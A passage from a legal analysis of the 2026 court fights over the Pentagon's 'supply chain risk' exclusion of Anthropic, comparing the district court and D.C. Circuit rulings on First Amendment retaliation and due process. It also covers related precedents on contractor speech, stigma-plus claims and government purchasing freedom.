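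The D.C. Circuit stated the test slightly differently. In the passage reprinted in Reason's *Anthropic's "Supply Chain Risk" Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026), Judge Katsas required the company to prove that it engaged in protected speech, that it suffered a "materially adverse action", and that the speech caused the action. He did not mention shifting the burden to the government, a step that can decide a case in which officials had more than one motive.

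A company that wins a retaliation claim gets an order stopping the retaliation, but probably no compensation. In *Egbert v. Boule* (2022), the Supreme Court refused to let people sue federal officers for damages over First Amendment retaliation. A company will therefore find it hard to use such a claim to recover money for business it lost before the court stepped in.

### Contractors who criticise the government

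Until 1996 it was unclear how far this protection covered contractors, because nobody has a right to government business and an agency can often drop a supplier for no reason. The Supreme Court addressed the question in two cases decided on the same day that June.

In *Board of County Commissioners v. Umbehr*, Keen Umbehr hauled rubbish for a Kansas county and publicly criticised its commissioners, who then ended his contract. In *O'Hare Truck Service v. City of Northlake*, the owner of a towing firm refused to contribute to the mayor's re-election campaign and supported his opponent, and the city took the firm off its list of towing companies. The Court held that the First Amendment protects contractors in both situations, so even a government that is free to end a contract for no reason can't end it because the contractor criticised it or declined to back its politicians.

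Contractors still get less protection than ordinary citizens. The Court borrowed a balancing test from *Pickering v. Board of Education* (1968), in which a school board had dismissed a teacher for writing to a newspaper about school funding. Under *Pickering*, the speech must address a matter of public concern, so a contractor that complains only about its own invoices may not qualify. If the speech does qualify, the court weighs it against the government's interest in running its services efficiently. Judges give weight to an agency's reasonable prediction that the speech will disrupt its work, so the agency need not wait for the disruption.

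If the Department had simply let Anthropic's agreement lapse because Amodei's newspaper interview made commanders doubt the company, a court would apply the *Pickering* balance. The government would have a fair chance of winning, since the military has an obvious interest in suppliers its officers trust.

The contractor in *Umbehr* already had a commercial relationship with the government, and the Court expressly did not decide what protection a new bidder has. Lin cites *Alpha Energy Savers v. Hansen*, a 2004 Ninth Circuit case, as applying the same approach to a refusal to award contracts. Outside the Ninth Circuit, an AI company that criticises the government and then loses its first bid has a less certain claim.

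Lin did not think the *Pickering* balance applied to Anthropic. The balance is for decisions about contracts, as the government's lawyer conceded at the hearing, and the measures against Anthropic went well beyond those. She also reasoned that officials had tried to make a public example of the company. Because making an example of a company deters others, she saw this as an attempt to regulate the industry, which a government does as a sovereign rather than as a customer.

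She added that the government would lose even under *Pickering*. The fear that Anthropic might secretly tamper with a model could not justify banning Claude at agencies with no national-security role, or banning military suppliers from doing non-military business with Anthropic.

Both conclusions depend on considering the three measures together, as the government agreed she should. The formal designation alone looks much more like a purchasing decision. A future Secretary who issues only a designation, with no boycott or presidential order, will have a stronger argument for the more lenient test.

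### Pressure through other companies

Officials can also hurt a critic by pressuring the firms it depends on. The main recent precedent is *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024). After a 2018 school shooting in Florida, New York's financial regulator, Maria Vullo, allegedly told executives at the insurance market Lloyd's that she would go easy on unrelated violations if they stopped insuring gun groups. The Supreme Court held unanimously that the NRA had a valid claim if this was true. An official may criticise an organisation and try to persuade others to shun it, but may not threaten those others to punish or suppress the organisation's speech.

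Hegseth's secondary boycott fits this pattern closely, because he announced it in a post that attacked the company's "ideology". Lin used *Vullo* more narrowly, to answer the government's argument that a dispute over contract terms involves no speech. She said the Supreme Court had rejected a similar argument in that case from New York, which said it was only regulating insurance practices.

*Vullo* will probably be most useful when officials issue no order. A court can find coercion in a private conversation if the listener would reasonably take it as a threat. But the company has to learn about the conversation, and its business partners may not want to testify against the government, their biggest customer. The Pentagon's February calls asking contractors how much they relied on Claude would be a hard case, since a question is not clearly a threat. Even under *Vullo*, the company must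 still show that officials meant to punish its speech.

### Whether Anthropic spoke, and whether the penalty would silence others

The government told Lin that "no speech or expressive conduct is at issue" because everything Anthropic had said related to a negotiation. She found no support for this argument. In *Janus v. AFSCME* (2018), a case about public-sector unions, the Supreme Court had recognised that contract talks with a government can raise matters of great public concern. Anthropic was also looking beyond its own contract to what limits should apply to the government's use of advanced AI.

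The D.C. Circuit agreed that Anthropic had engaged in protected speech, but the two courts described that speech differently. Katsas described it as the company's advocacy about the safe use of AI. Lin included Anthropic's statements to the Department, "privately and publicly", of its red lines and the reasons for them. The difference matters for causation because the Department had tolerated Anthropic's general advocacy for years, which makes it easy to deny that the advocacy caused the Department to act. It is much harder to separate the company's refusal from its public explanation of it.

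Neither court doubted that the penalty was severe enough. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California had evidence that more than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic about the government's measures, many of them afraid of being associated with the company. One partner, with a contract worth millions of dollars a year, switched to a competing model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration, an agency with no part in the dispute. Anthropic estimated that the measures would cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars if they stood. By October the company was saying that the blacklisting had already cost it billions in lost business, according to CNA's *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding*.

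The evidence that other people fell silent is weaker. Thirty-eight employees of major AI companies told Lin that the measures would discourage professional debate about the technology's risks. Trade associations said their members feared similar treatment without any findings or process. In TechNet's *Trade Associations Amicus Brief* (2026), four technology groups also told the D.C. Circuit that the government's actions threatened their members' own First Amendment rights. All of them had an interest in the outcome, and Lin's ruling does not identify a particular statement that someone decided not to make, though people who keep quiet for fear of the government are unlikely to say so in a court filing.

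Anthropic kept speaking out during the dispute. When the D.C. Circuit refused in April to suspend the exclusion, it remarked that Anthropic had not proved that the dispute was deterring it from speaking while the case went on, MeriTalk reported. But the court was then deciding whether Anthropic needed emergency relief. The ordinary test for retaliation is how a typical speaker would react, so a company does not lose its claim because it was unusually determined to keep speaking. In September, the same court held that the exclusion "plainly" counted as a materially adverse action.

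### Why the courts disagreed about the cause

The main disagreement was about why the government acted. Katsas found that the Department excluded Anthropic because it refused a contract term, and that Anthropic's advocacy played no part. The same three judges had already called the refusal the "impetus" for the exclusion in their April order, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). Henderson's dissent did not decide the speech claim, so no appeals judge has yet sided with Anthropic on it.

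Katsas relied mainly on timing. Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety since its founding, yet the Department awarded it a large contract in July 2025 and tried to expand the relationship. When Amodei published his long essay in January 2026, the Department kept negotiating. It acted only when the talks broke down in late February.

Lin drew the opposite conclusion from the same period. Anthropic's usage restrictions had been in place for years, and the Department had praised the company and cleared it for secret work. Nobody in the record called it untrustworthy until newspapers reported the dispute. Hegseth then threatened to designate it, and he and the President announced the penalties the day after Amodei's public statement of 26 February.

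That statement was both Anthropic's final refusal and its most prominent criticism of the Department's demand. If the government reacted to the statement on 27 February, the timing doesn't show whether it was reacting to the refusal or the criticism.

Hegseth's ultimatum, which came two days before Amodei's statement, is the best evidence for the D.C. Circuit's view. Lin took the breadth of the punishment as a sign of retaliation, but the ultimatum had already tied the punishment, including its breadth, to Anthropic's refusal. It also implied that Anthropic could keep criticising the government as long as it signed.

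The government later weakened this argument. Its lawyers told Lin that Anthropic might secretly alter a model to reflect its own moral judgments "regardless of DoW's contractual rights". Lin took this as a concession that signing would not have saved the company. That is a fair reading of the government's position in the summer, but it is weaker evidence of what Hegseth would have done in February if Amodei had signed.

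Michael's memorandum is the best evidence for Lin's view. Besides objecting to the contract terms, he complained that the company had used the talks for its own publicity, behaved in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press" and "opted to publicly spat with DoW". Because Michael gave public criticism as one of his reasons, it is hard to say that it had nothing to do with the decision. Given the memorandum, which the passage in Reason does not discuss, Katsas's statement that he could "discern no causal connection" looks too strong.

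The two social-media posts are more ambiguous than either court acknowledged. Katsas thought that "pungent" political language is seldom a good guide to whether an executive action is lawful, and noted that Hegseth had called Anthropic's behaviour a lesson in how not "to do business" with the Pentagon. Lin noted that both posts accused the company of trying to "strong-arm" the military, which she took to mean pressure through the press because the private talks had been polite. But the President went straight on to complain that Anthropic wanted the Department to obey its terms of service, which sounds like an objection to the contract. The phrases "sanctimonious rhetoric" and "Radical Left, woke company", however, are plainly about the company's views.

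Even Amodei gave a mixed account of why the Department disfavoured Anthropic. In an internal memorandum of 27 February, which leaked on 4 March, he told employees it was because the company had not supported President Trump, because it supported AI regulation, and because it had held to its red lines. The first two reasons concern politics and speech, but the third is the company's refusal.

The courts were also reviewing different government actions. Lin was reviewing the President's order, the boycott and the Section 3252 designation, while the D.C. Circuit was reviewing only the Department's exclusion of Anthropic under Section 4713. Because the claim before Lin was constitutional, she could also consider sworn statements from outside the government's official record, including the account of the cordial February meeting. A quarrel over military terms is a plausible reason for the Department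 to stop using Claude, but a poor one for the Treasury and the federal housing regulator, which also stopped using it.

The government probably would not have acted against Anthropic without the refusal, and the publicity probably made its response harsher. Because the government's motives were mixed, much depends on which side has the burden of proof. Lin's test required the government to show that it would have treated a company that kept quiet the same way, and she found that it had not shown this. Under the test as Katsas stated it, Anthropic had to prove that its speech caused the exclusion.

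For now, the D.C. Circuit's answer matters more to other companies, because every challenge to a Section 4713 exclusion has to go to that court. Unless the full court or the Supreme Court overturns it, officials who use Section 4713 can defend the exclusion by pointing to a contract term the company turned down.

### A company that refuses silently

Suppose a developer crosses out "all lawful uses" in the Department's draft contract and sends it back without comment. The developer also says nothing publicly. The Department then designates the developer a supply-chain risk.

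This developer has almost no speech to point to. The closest Supreme Court precedent is probably *Rumsfeld v. Forum for Academic and Institutional Rights* (2006). Some law schools had restricted military recruiters to protest the armed forces' policy on gay service members, and Congress threatened their universities' funding unless the recruiters got the same access as other employers. The schools argued that treating the recruiters differently was a form of expression. The Court disagreed, partly because an observer would not know that a school was protesting unless the school explained itself. Similarly, an observer could not tell from a deleted contract clause whether the developer objected to autonomous weapons, was worried about lawsuits, or was holding out for more money.

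The First Amendment therefore protects a company's explanation of its refusal much better than the refusal itself. On Lin's reasoning, private emails explaining a refusal are also protected speech. But a company that explained itself only in such emails would have trouble proving that they caused the penalty, because much of Lin's evidence of motive concerned publicity, including Michael's complaints about the press and the government's reaction to a public statement.

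In its defence, the government told Lin that the Department would have seen the same risk if Anthropic had refused "without making any public statements". It also told the D.C. Circuit that the decision was about Anthropic's "conduct, not its protected speech", as Law & Crime reported. If that is right, a company that refused silently would suffer the same penalty and have no retaliation claim. The penalty counts as retaliation if Anthropic could have avoided it by keeping quiet. This leaves a company's lawyers with an awkward choice, because going public may provoke the government but also gives the company its best constitutional argument.

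A more careful Secretary could also make retaliation harder to prove by posting nothing, leaving the press out of the memorandum and mentioning only the refused term. In another 2026 case, brought by a federal employees' union, the Ninth Circuit found no retaliation in an executive order whose text was neutral, even though the talking points issued with it contained hostile remarks. Lin distinguished that case because the hostility towards Anthropic was in the measures themselves.

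The Constitution protects some refusals directly. The towing company's owner in *O'Hare* had declined to contribute to the mayor's campaign, and the Court protected him because the city was demanding political support. An AI company would have a similar claim if the Department demanded that it endorse the administration's AI policy. Permission to use the company's software is much harder to describe as political support.

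The Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression's *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2026), filed with several other groups, including the Electronic Frontier Foundation and the Cato Institute, argues that Claude's design and safeguards are themselves protected expression. This argument has some support in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), where the Supreme Court said that a social-media company engages in expression when it selects and arranges posts according to its own standards. A developer that trains a model not to write propaganda makes a similar kind of choice.

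If courts accepted this theory, even a developer that had not spoken publicly might have a claim. The D.C. Circuit upheld the exclusion partly because Anthropic trains Claude to decline certain tasks, and under this theory the government would be penalising expression. The theory is weakest for the uses in dispute, because a customer who has a model pick out targets or combine location records wants it to do a job rather than express a view. Anthropic had also imposed the two disputed restrictions by contract, not by training. Lin decided the case on ordinary retaliation and left the company's broader theories of viewpoint discrimination unresolved.

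### Conditions on government money

A company that has not spoken out could instead challenge the government's demand. Under the doctrine of unconstitutional conditions, the government sometimes cannot require people to give up a constitutional right in exchange for a benefit, even one it was free to withhold.

The most useful precedent is *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society International* (2013). Congress funded groups fighting HIV and AIDS abroad, but required them to adopt a policy explicitly opposing prostitution. Some groups feared this would alienate the people they were trying to help. The Supreme Court struck down the requirement. It reasoned that the government can usually set conditions that define what it is paying for, but can't use the money to control what recipients say outside the funded programme.

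An AI company could argue that an "all lawful uses" term forces it to abandon a public commitment as a condition of doing business. The company would not need to prove anyone's motive, because the condition is written into the contract, and Hegseth's January memorandum requires it in every AI contract the Department signs. The company could also sue without having made any public statement, and perhaps before the government had punished it.

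The argument has serious limits. An "all lawful uses" term covers how the Department uses a product it has bought, so it seems to be part of what defines the purchase. A company that accepts the term can still campaign against autonomous weapons and restrict its other customers however it likes. The Supreme Court reasoned similarly in *Rust v. Sullivan* (1991), when it upheld a ban on abortion counselling in federally funded family-planning projects because clinics could still offer it in separate projects with other money.

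The company would also have to identify a constitutional right that the term takes away, and no court has clearly recognised a right to control how a customer uses software. A newspaper's challenge failed on this requirement in *Arkansas Times v. Waldrip* (2022), decided by the Eighth Circuit, a federal appeals court in the Midwest. Arkansas required state contractors to certify that they would not boycott Israel, and the newspaper refused. The condition covered purchases unrelated to the newspaper's state contracts, but the court upheld it because it regarded the decision not to buy something as commercial conduct, not speech.

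The argument would be much stronger if the Department tried to control what a company says outside the contract, for example by requiring it to stop publishing research on the risks of its models or to declare that autonomous weapons are safe. A demand that the company drop its restrictions for civilian customers would also apply outside the contract, but the company would still have to persuade a court that those restrictions are a form of speech.

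### The law firms' cases

Four law firms have won cases in which the government could not attribute its actions to a refused contract term. In March and April 2025 President Trump signed orders punishing several firms for their clients and for lawyers they had hired. The orders suspended security clearances, ended federal contracts, barred the firms' employees from federal buildings and put pressure on the firms' clients. According to CBS News' *Justice Department moves to drop defense of Trump's executive orders*, the President attacked Perkins Coie because it had represented Hillary Clinton in the 2016 campaign. WilmerHale and Jenner & Block had employed lawyers who investigated Russian interference in that election, and Susman Godfrey had represented a voting-machine company that sued Fox News.

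All four firms sued, and four different trial judges in Washington ruled that the orders were unconstitutional. The cases help Anthropic because they involved similar powers. The President has wide discretion over clearances and contracts, but the judges held that he could not use that discretion to punish firms for the clients they represented.

The law firm rulings offer little help to a company that refuses a government demand. The orders against the firms named the clients and lawyers that had angered the President, and a firm's work for a client is itself protected activity. Anthropic's opponents can accept these rulings and still argue that the Department acted because of a contract term rather than protected activity.

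The cases also show that this protection depends heavily on the victim's willingness to sue. WHIO's *Appeals court to hear arguments over Trump's orders* reports that at least nine other firms settled and, by the White House's count, promised nearly $1 billion of free legal work for causes the White House supported. Several of the firms that sued said the orders would effectively have bankrupted them. An AI company that relies heavily on federal customers might well settle too, even with a strong legal case.

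The government's appeals are before the D.C. Circuit. In March 2026 the Justice Department said it was dropping them, then reversed that decision less than 24 hours later. A three-judge panel heard the case in May. Associated Press' *Law firms urge appeals court to keep blocking Trump's sanctions against them* (2026) reports that the government's lawyer, Abhishek Kambli, relied on precedents about the President's authority over security clearances, and that Paul Clement, for the firms, said lawyers cannot represent clients properly "while walking on eggshells".

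The panel had apparently not ruled by 19 November. Simson (2026), in *Law Firm Exec Order Case Could Go To High Court*, reported that Clement could imagine the government taking the case to the Supreme Court, especially if the panel splits. Two days earlier, Knezevich (2026), in *White House Ordered To Provide Docs On BigLaw Deals*, reported that a federal judge in Washington had ordered the White House to hand over records about the orders and the settlements, which may reveal more about its motives.

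If the panel holds that courts cannot examine the President's motives when he invokes national security, an AI company excluded under Section 4713 will find it even harder to prove retaliation, because the same court hears its case. If the firms win, the company will still have to show that the government punished it for what it said rather than for what it refused to sign.

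## The right to notice and a hearing before exclusion

Anthropic also sued under the Fifth Amendment's Due Process Clause. This claim depends on whether officials told the company the grounds for excluding it, and considered its answer, before the exclusion took effect. Unlike a retaliation claim, it does not require a company to prove officials' motives or show that it said anything, so a developer that refused a contract term without comment could also bring it. Lin accepted Anthropic's due process claim in August, and the D.C. Circuit rejected it in September.

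### Ordinary suspension and debarment

The Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), the main rulebook for federal purchasing, has long included a procedure for excluding contractors the government does not trust. President Trump ordered a rewrite of the FAR in April 2025, and agencies began using new text before the formal rules changed, so a company may need to check which version its agency applies. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California still cited the codified debarment rules in August 2026.

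Under the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), an agency can debar a company that a court has convicted or found liable for fraud, bribery, bid-rigging or similar misconduct. Without a judgment, the agency needs evidence that misconduct, such as a wilful failure to perform a contract, more likely than not occurred. A catch-all covers any other cause serious enough to affect the company's "present responsibility", meaning its fitness to hold contracts now. A company that declines a proposed term has not broken a contract, so an agency would have to rely on the catch-all to debar it. Another obstacle is the FAR's rule that debarment is for protecting the government, not for punishment.

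The agency first sends the company a notice of proposed debarment with its reasons. The company has 30 days to answer in writing, in person or through a representative. If the company raises a genuine dispute about important facts, and the case does not rest on a conviction, it can call witnesses and cross-examine the agency's. The agency head or a designee then decides, and in practice this is usually someone who had no part in the contract dispute. Debarment generally lasts no more than three years and applies across the executive branch, though existing contracts can normally continue.

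Notice and a hearing protect a company less than they appear to, because it cannot win new contracts once the agency proposes to debar it. An agency that needs to act even faster can suspend a company on "adequate evidence", a lower standard than debarment requires, and hear its answer afterwards. A suspension usually ends within 12 months, or 18 at most, unless the government starts legal proceedings. The ordinary rules therefore already allow for emergencies, but with a time limit, whereas the Section 3252 designation of Anthropic had no end date. The designation took effect at once, and the Department gave Anthropic 30 days to appeal.

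Section 3252 leaves out the steps in the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR). Lin guessed that this was because Congress was thinking of hostile foreign actors, who mostly have no due-process rights. An American company has those rights even if the statute leaves out the steps.

### De facto debarment

An agency can also exclude a company without formally debarring it, which lawyers call de facto debarment. The leading case is *Old Dominion Dairy Products v. Secretary of Defense* (1980). Old Dominion sold milk products to American military bases overseas. Contracting officers turned it down for new work because they had concluded that it lacked integrity, and it learned of the charge only after the work had gone to other companies. The D.C. Circuit held that an agency that makes such a finding without opening a debarment case must tell the company the charge as soon as possible, so that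 the company can respond before it loses the contract.

An agency could meet this modest requirement by sending a letter and waiting a short time. The court did not demand a trial or even a formal hearing.

To prove de facto debarment, a company must show that an agency has said it will not award the company future contracts, or has acted in a way that shows this. Losing one bid is not enough. Such a refusal is usually hard to prove because few officials announce a blacklist. It was not hard for Anthropic, because the President had written that the government "will not do business with them again". TechNet and three other technology groups argued in their brief to the D.C. Circuit that the Department had effectively debarred the company without the process it was due.

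### Stigma plus a lost right

The Fifth Amendment protects life, liberty and property, and reputation alone does not count as any of these. A company that complains of a damaging label must therefore show harm to its reputation together with something more, which courts call "stigma plus."

The idea comes from *Wisconsin v. Constantineau* (1971). A police chief had posted notices in a town's liquor shops forbidding the sale of alcohol to a named woman. The notices disgraced her and took away a right that everyone else in town had, and the Supreme Court held that she should have been notified and given a chance to object before they were posted.

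In *General Electric v. Jackson* (2010), the D.C. Circuit described two ways to supply the "plus". The first is to show that the government deprived the company of something to which it has a legal right. For contractors, this is the right to be considered for government work on the same terms as everyone else. No company has a right to win a contract, but a formal bar on competing for a whole category of contracts counts as a loss under the Constitution. The second is to show that the stigma is so severe that it "broadly precludes" the company from its line of business. General Electric lost its challenge to orders to clean up pollution. It complained that the orders hurt its share price, brand and credit, but the court did not think investors' reactions deprived the company of any right.

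A company that gets this far must still show that it received too little process, or received it too late. Courts usually apply the balancing test from *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), a case about stopping disability benefits. They weigh the importance of what the company stands to lose, the risk that the government's procedure will lead to a mistake (and how much extra steps would reduce it), and the government's interest, including its need to act quickly.

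### The *Hesai* decision

The most useful recent precedent concerns a Chinese company. Since 2021, federal law has required the Secretary of Defense to publish a yearly list of "Chinese military companies" operating in the United States. The Defense Department cannot buy from a listed company, and the Departments of Homeland Security and Energy cannot give it certain contracts, grants or loans. The statute does not require the Secretary to warn a company before listing it.

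Hesai makes lidar sensors, which use light to measure distances, mainly for driver-assistance systems and self-driving cars. The Secretary listed the company in January 2024, and Hesai sued that May. In October, while the case was pending, the Secretary withdrew the listing and imposed a new one the same day. The new listing included additional grounds and evidence that Hesai had not seen. A trial judge upheld it. He thought any failure to give notice was harmless, because Hesai had not shown that notice would have changed anything.

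On 18 August 2026 the D.C. Circuit unanimously reversed. Judge Garcia (2026), in *Hesai Technology Co., Ltd. v. United States Department of Defense*, found that Hesai met both parts of the stigma-plus test. Nobody disputed the harm to Hesai's reputation, and the bar on contracts and grants satisfied the second part. The government objected that Hesai had not named a contract it wanted and could not get. Garcia answered that the disqualification itself is the loss, just as the Supreme Court had never asked whether the woman in Wisconsin planned to buy alcohol.

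Garcia took the required procedure from two earlier cases about groups the State Department had labelled foreign terrorist organisations. Before the decision is final, the Secretary must tell the company that he intends to list it, give it the unclassified material he plans to rely on, and let it reply at least in writing. He can postpone these steps only if he has a "particularized" reason why notice would harm security in that case. The government's best argument was that a company with advance warning might restructure to hide its links to Beijing. Garcia pointed out that Hesai was publicly traded and had already been on the list for months, so it had every reason to hide such links before the second listing, even without notice.

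Hesai did not have to say what evidence it would have submitted. A company that has not seen the case against it can hardly know what evidence would rebut it. Garcia admitted that he could not assume either that a response would have changed the Secretary's mind or that it would not have.

Hesai nevertheless stayed on the list. The court sent the matter back to the Secretary for a proper procedure and left the 2024 listing in force in the meantime, as it had done in the terrorism cases. After more than two years of litigation, Hesai had won the right to argue its case to the Secretary, who had already listed it three times, including on a new list in June 2026.

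Two other rulings from the same month show that the outcome depends on the argument a company makes. The drone maker DJI, which was on the same list, also brought a due-process claim, but based it only on the argument that the listing broadly shut it out of its trade. McNabb (2026) reports in *Appeals Court Partially Reverses Ruling in DJI Challenge to Pentagon Designation* that the D.C. Circuit rejected that claim on 14 August, in another opinion by Garcia, and that DJI stayed on the list. The pharmaceutical company WuXi AppTec did better by disputing the government's facts. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) reports that on 7 August a trial judge in Washington barred the Department from enforcing WuXi's listing after finding factual flaws in all three of the government's reasons.

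### A national-security label and a rising valuation

Lin decided Anthropic's case nine days after *Hesai* and relied heavily on that decision. The government's measures easily met the "plus" requirement because they barred Anthropic from federal work and from dealing with defence contractors. The government said that some agencies had not yet complied when she first blocked the measures in March. She replied that the orders' requirements mattered, not how quickly agencies carried them out.

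The government had a better argument about stigma. It cited press reports from April and June on Anthropic's rapid revenue growth, and questioned how a company growing so fast could have been stigmatized. Lin gave little weight to figures from a period when her injunction was in force. She also thought they were irrelevant, because the formal designation called Anthropic an adversary and a national security risk, which is stigmatizing regardless of sales.

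The D.C. Circuit majority rejected Anthropic's due-process claim because of the process the company received after the exclusion. The majority was also sceptical about the stigma to Anthropic, given its reported valuation of more than $900 billion, but according to National Law Review, this came up in discussing the statutory question of whether the Department could have used a less intrusive measure.

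A company's valuation should not matter much to the constitutional claim. A falling share price could not give General Electric a protected right, so it is hard to see why a rising valuation should deprive Anthropic of one. Commercial success is relevant when a company claims that the government has broadly shut it out of its trade. An AI developer with fast-growing private sales would probably lose on that theory, as DJI did, and Lin did not rule on it. The right to compete for government contracts is a safer basis for a claim, because a company can lose that right completely and still grow.

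### Whether urgency excused prior notice

Hegseth had warned Anthropic on 24 February that he would designate it if it did not sign, but this threat did not give notice of the grounds. Lin found that Anthropic knew the Department disliked its contract terms but learned the factual case against it only after it had sued. Neither the President's order nor Hegseth's post offered a way to appeal within the government, before or after exclusion.

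She then asked whether an emergency justified this. Her example of a real emergency was freezing a suspected terrorist group's bank account, where a warning would give the group time to move the money. She found no similar emergency here, because the government no longer claimed that Anthropic could interfere with a model already in use, and the Department itself decides when to install a new one. Any concern about a future model could wait until Anthropic had replied. She therefore held that the chance to ask for reconsideration or go to court was not enough.

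For the Section 4713 exclusion, Hegseth had relied on the statute's exception for an "urgent national security interest". In April, the D.C. Circuit judges refused to suspend the exclusion. NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk* reported that they listed what qualifies as such an interest among the "novel and difficult" questions in the case. The judges were also reluctant to manage the Department's AI supply during what they called "an active military conflict".

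By September, the D.C. Circuit majority had held that the Department satisfied due process by promptly telling Anthropic about the exclusion and the reasons for it, then giving the company a fair opportunity to contest it. The hearing could come after the exclusion because of the need to act quickly.

The wartime setting, which was absent in *Hesai*, is a serious consideration, because an officer who is unsure whether a tool will work cannot wait a month to find out. However, the Department can stop using a product at any time without notice. The notice rule applies to the formal exclusion, which also binds contractors, and the government's own timetable suggests that this step was less urgent. The normal notice period is 30 days, and the Department allowed up to 180 days for removing Claude. It could have given notice on 3 March, read Anthropic's reply in early April and still removed Claude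 by the same date.

The government could answer that contractors would have kept building Claude into military systems during those 30 days, making it harder to remove. That is a fair concern, though a less serious one than a model failing in combat. It seems unlikely to meet the standard in *Hesai*, which requires a specific reason why giving notice to this company would cause harm.

### Whether the later hearing cured the missing one

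Anthropic also argued that Hegseth had misused the statute's exception for urgency. The majority held that even if he had, the error was harmless. *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), from the news site Bot Mutiny, reports the events the majority relied on. The Department sent a supplementary notice with its supporting materials on 19 March, Anthropic responded, and on 3 June the Secretary refused to reconsider. The majority said that Anthropic had "already mounted a failed challenge" and so could not show that an earlier hearing would have helped.

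This is the best way to reconcile the ruling with *Hesai*. In that case, no official had considered Hesai's answer before the court ruled, so the court could only guess at its effect. In Anthropic's case, the Secretary had the company's answer, and it did not change his mind.

The circumstances of the second review make it less convincing. The supplementary notice came ten days after Anthropic sued, the same day the government filed its opposition to the company's emergency motion. The refusal came two weeks after the appeals judges heard oral argument. According to the legal news service MLex, Anthropic complained that the government should have told it sooner that the designation had been reaffirmed. By June, a Secretary who changed his mind would have been conceding a case his lawyers had just argued. The main practical reason to hold the hearing first is that an official who has not yet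 acted can change course much more easily.

Lin reached the opposite result on harmless error, although she was considering different omissions. The Department had skipped steps under Section 3252, including a real examination of milder measures and a risk assessment from the right official. Under Ninth Circuit precedent, an error is harmless only if it "clearly had no bearing" on the procedure or the outcome. The government argued that the errors were harmless because Hegseth was committed to his decision and Congress had not asked for more information. Lin said that a committed official might still change his mind with better information, and that nobody could know what Congress would have done with a proper briefing.

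The court in California and the D.C. Circuit panel in *Hesai* both counted doubt about what a hearing would have achieved against the government. Under the D.C. Circuit's Anthropic ruling, however, the government could remove that doubt by holding the hearing late and ruling against the company. A different panel had decided *Hesai* five weeks earlier, and one panel cannot overrule another. If the full court grants the rehearing that Anthropic has requested, it could decide how to reconcile the two rulings.

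### A hearing before an official who has already decided

When Hegseth announced the designation on X, he wrote, "This decision is final." It is reasonable to doubt that a letter from Anthropic's lawyers would have changed his mind, whenever it arrived.

In *Biden v. Texas* (2022), the Supreme Court accepted that a cabinet secretary may prefer a result before the formal review begins. But the agency in that case spent six weeks on the review. Michael wrote his justification for Anthropic's designation within one business day of Hegseth's order, and Lin called the outcome a "foreordained conclusion".

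There is some tension in Lin's ruling, because notice would not have changed the outcome if it was already decided, yet she also held that the missing steps might have mattered. Perhaps both can be true, because Hegseth was committed to a decision that rested partly on a mistake. Lin thought that Anthropic could easily have corrected the Department's "core misunderstanding" about its access to Claude, and the government dropped that claim once the company produced its evidence. In court, the government complained that Anthropic should have sent one of its technical declarations to the Department instead. Lin found this odd, since the company had not known what it was supposed to rebut.

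But the correction changed only the government's reasons, because the Secretary reaffirmed the exclusion under Section 4713. Officials who have publicly staked their authority on a decision will usually find another reason for it if the first one fails.

A prior hearing could have helped Anthropic even if it had not persuaded Hegseth. A 30-day notice period would have given the company time to seek a court order before its customers became alarmed. The two sides might also have finished negotiating, since Michael thought they were "very close" on 4 March. But a pending designation is a powerful threat, and the Department might have used those 30 days mainly to pressure Anthropic into signing.

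The Federal Acquisition Regulation usually gives the decision to an official who isn't already committed to an outcome. Under Section 4713, the agency head both considers the company's objections and makes the determination. Normally he must hear the company before deciding, but if he finds an urgent need, he can decide first and hear it later. The D.C. Circuit's ruling gives a future Secretary little reason to hear a company first, because his later rejection of its arguments can serve as proof that an earlier hearing would have been useless.

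A company in this position should still answer in full. The D.C. Circuit reviews a Section 4713 exclusion mainly on the record the agency files, so a detailed response is the company's best chance to get its evidence before the judges.

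## What the government may do as an ordinary buyer

On 31 August 2026, four days after Lin ruled for Anthropic, the Department of War announced that it was adding ChatGPT and Grok to GenAI.mil (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal*). The Department and Anthropic had begun arguing over this platform a year earlier. The Department could have made the same choice even if Anthropic had won in both courts, because a ruling that bars the government from punishing a company does not require it to buy from that company.

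### The freedom to choose suppliers

In *Perkins v. Lukens Steel* (1940), several steel producers challenged the minimum wages that the Labor Secretary had set for firms selling steel to the government, arguing that she had misread the statute. The Supreme Court threw out the case without deciding whether they were right. It reasoned that the wage rules were instructions to the government's own purchasing agents on how to buy and gave sellers no rights. The government, like a private business, could "determine those with whom it will deal" and set its own terms.

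Congress has since limited this freedom. The Competition in Contracting Act of 1984 normally requires agencies to hold open competitions, and it allows restrictive requirements only as far as the agency's needs justify them. Losing bidders can also sue, which the steel producers could not do. But these rules entitle an AI company only to fair consideration of its bid. Lin wrote that the Department is "undisputedly free to select the AI vendor of its choice".

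A company's best protection against an ordinary buyer is therefore the buyer's need for its product. Anthropic had this protection while Claude was the only AI model on the Department's classified network. It lost much of that protection on 1 May, when the Department announced its agreements with Anthropic's rivals. *Pentagon strikes deals with 7 Big Tech companies after shunning Anthropic* (Valinsky, 2026) noted that signing so many competitors could give the administration leverage over Anthropic.

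### Ending a contract or letting it run out

An agency can usually end a contract through termination for convenience. This right is so well established that in *G.L. Christian & Associates v. United States* (1963) a federal court read it into a contract that did not mention it. For commercial products, the agency typically pays for the share of the work done and for reasonable costs that the termination caused. It does not pay the profit the company expected on the rest.

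A contractor can recover more by proving that the agency acted in bad faith, but few succeed. Courts presume that officials act honestly, and in *Am-Pro Protective Agency v. United States* (2002) the Federal Circuit, which hears most contract appeals, required clear and convincing evidence to overcome that presumption. In practice the contractor usually has to show that an official specifically meant to injure it. Hegseth's post accusing Anthropic of betrayal would be unusually good evidence of that intent. There would be almost no such evidence if a Secretary wrote only that the Department had found a supplier with better terms.

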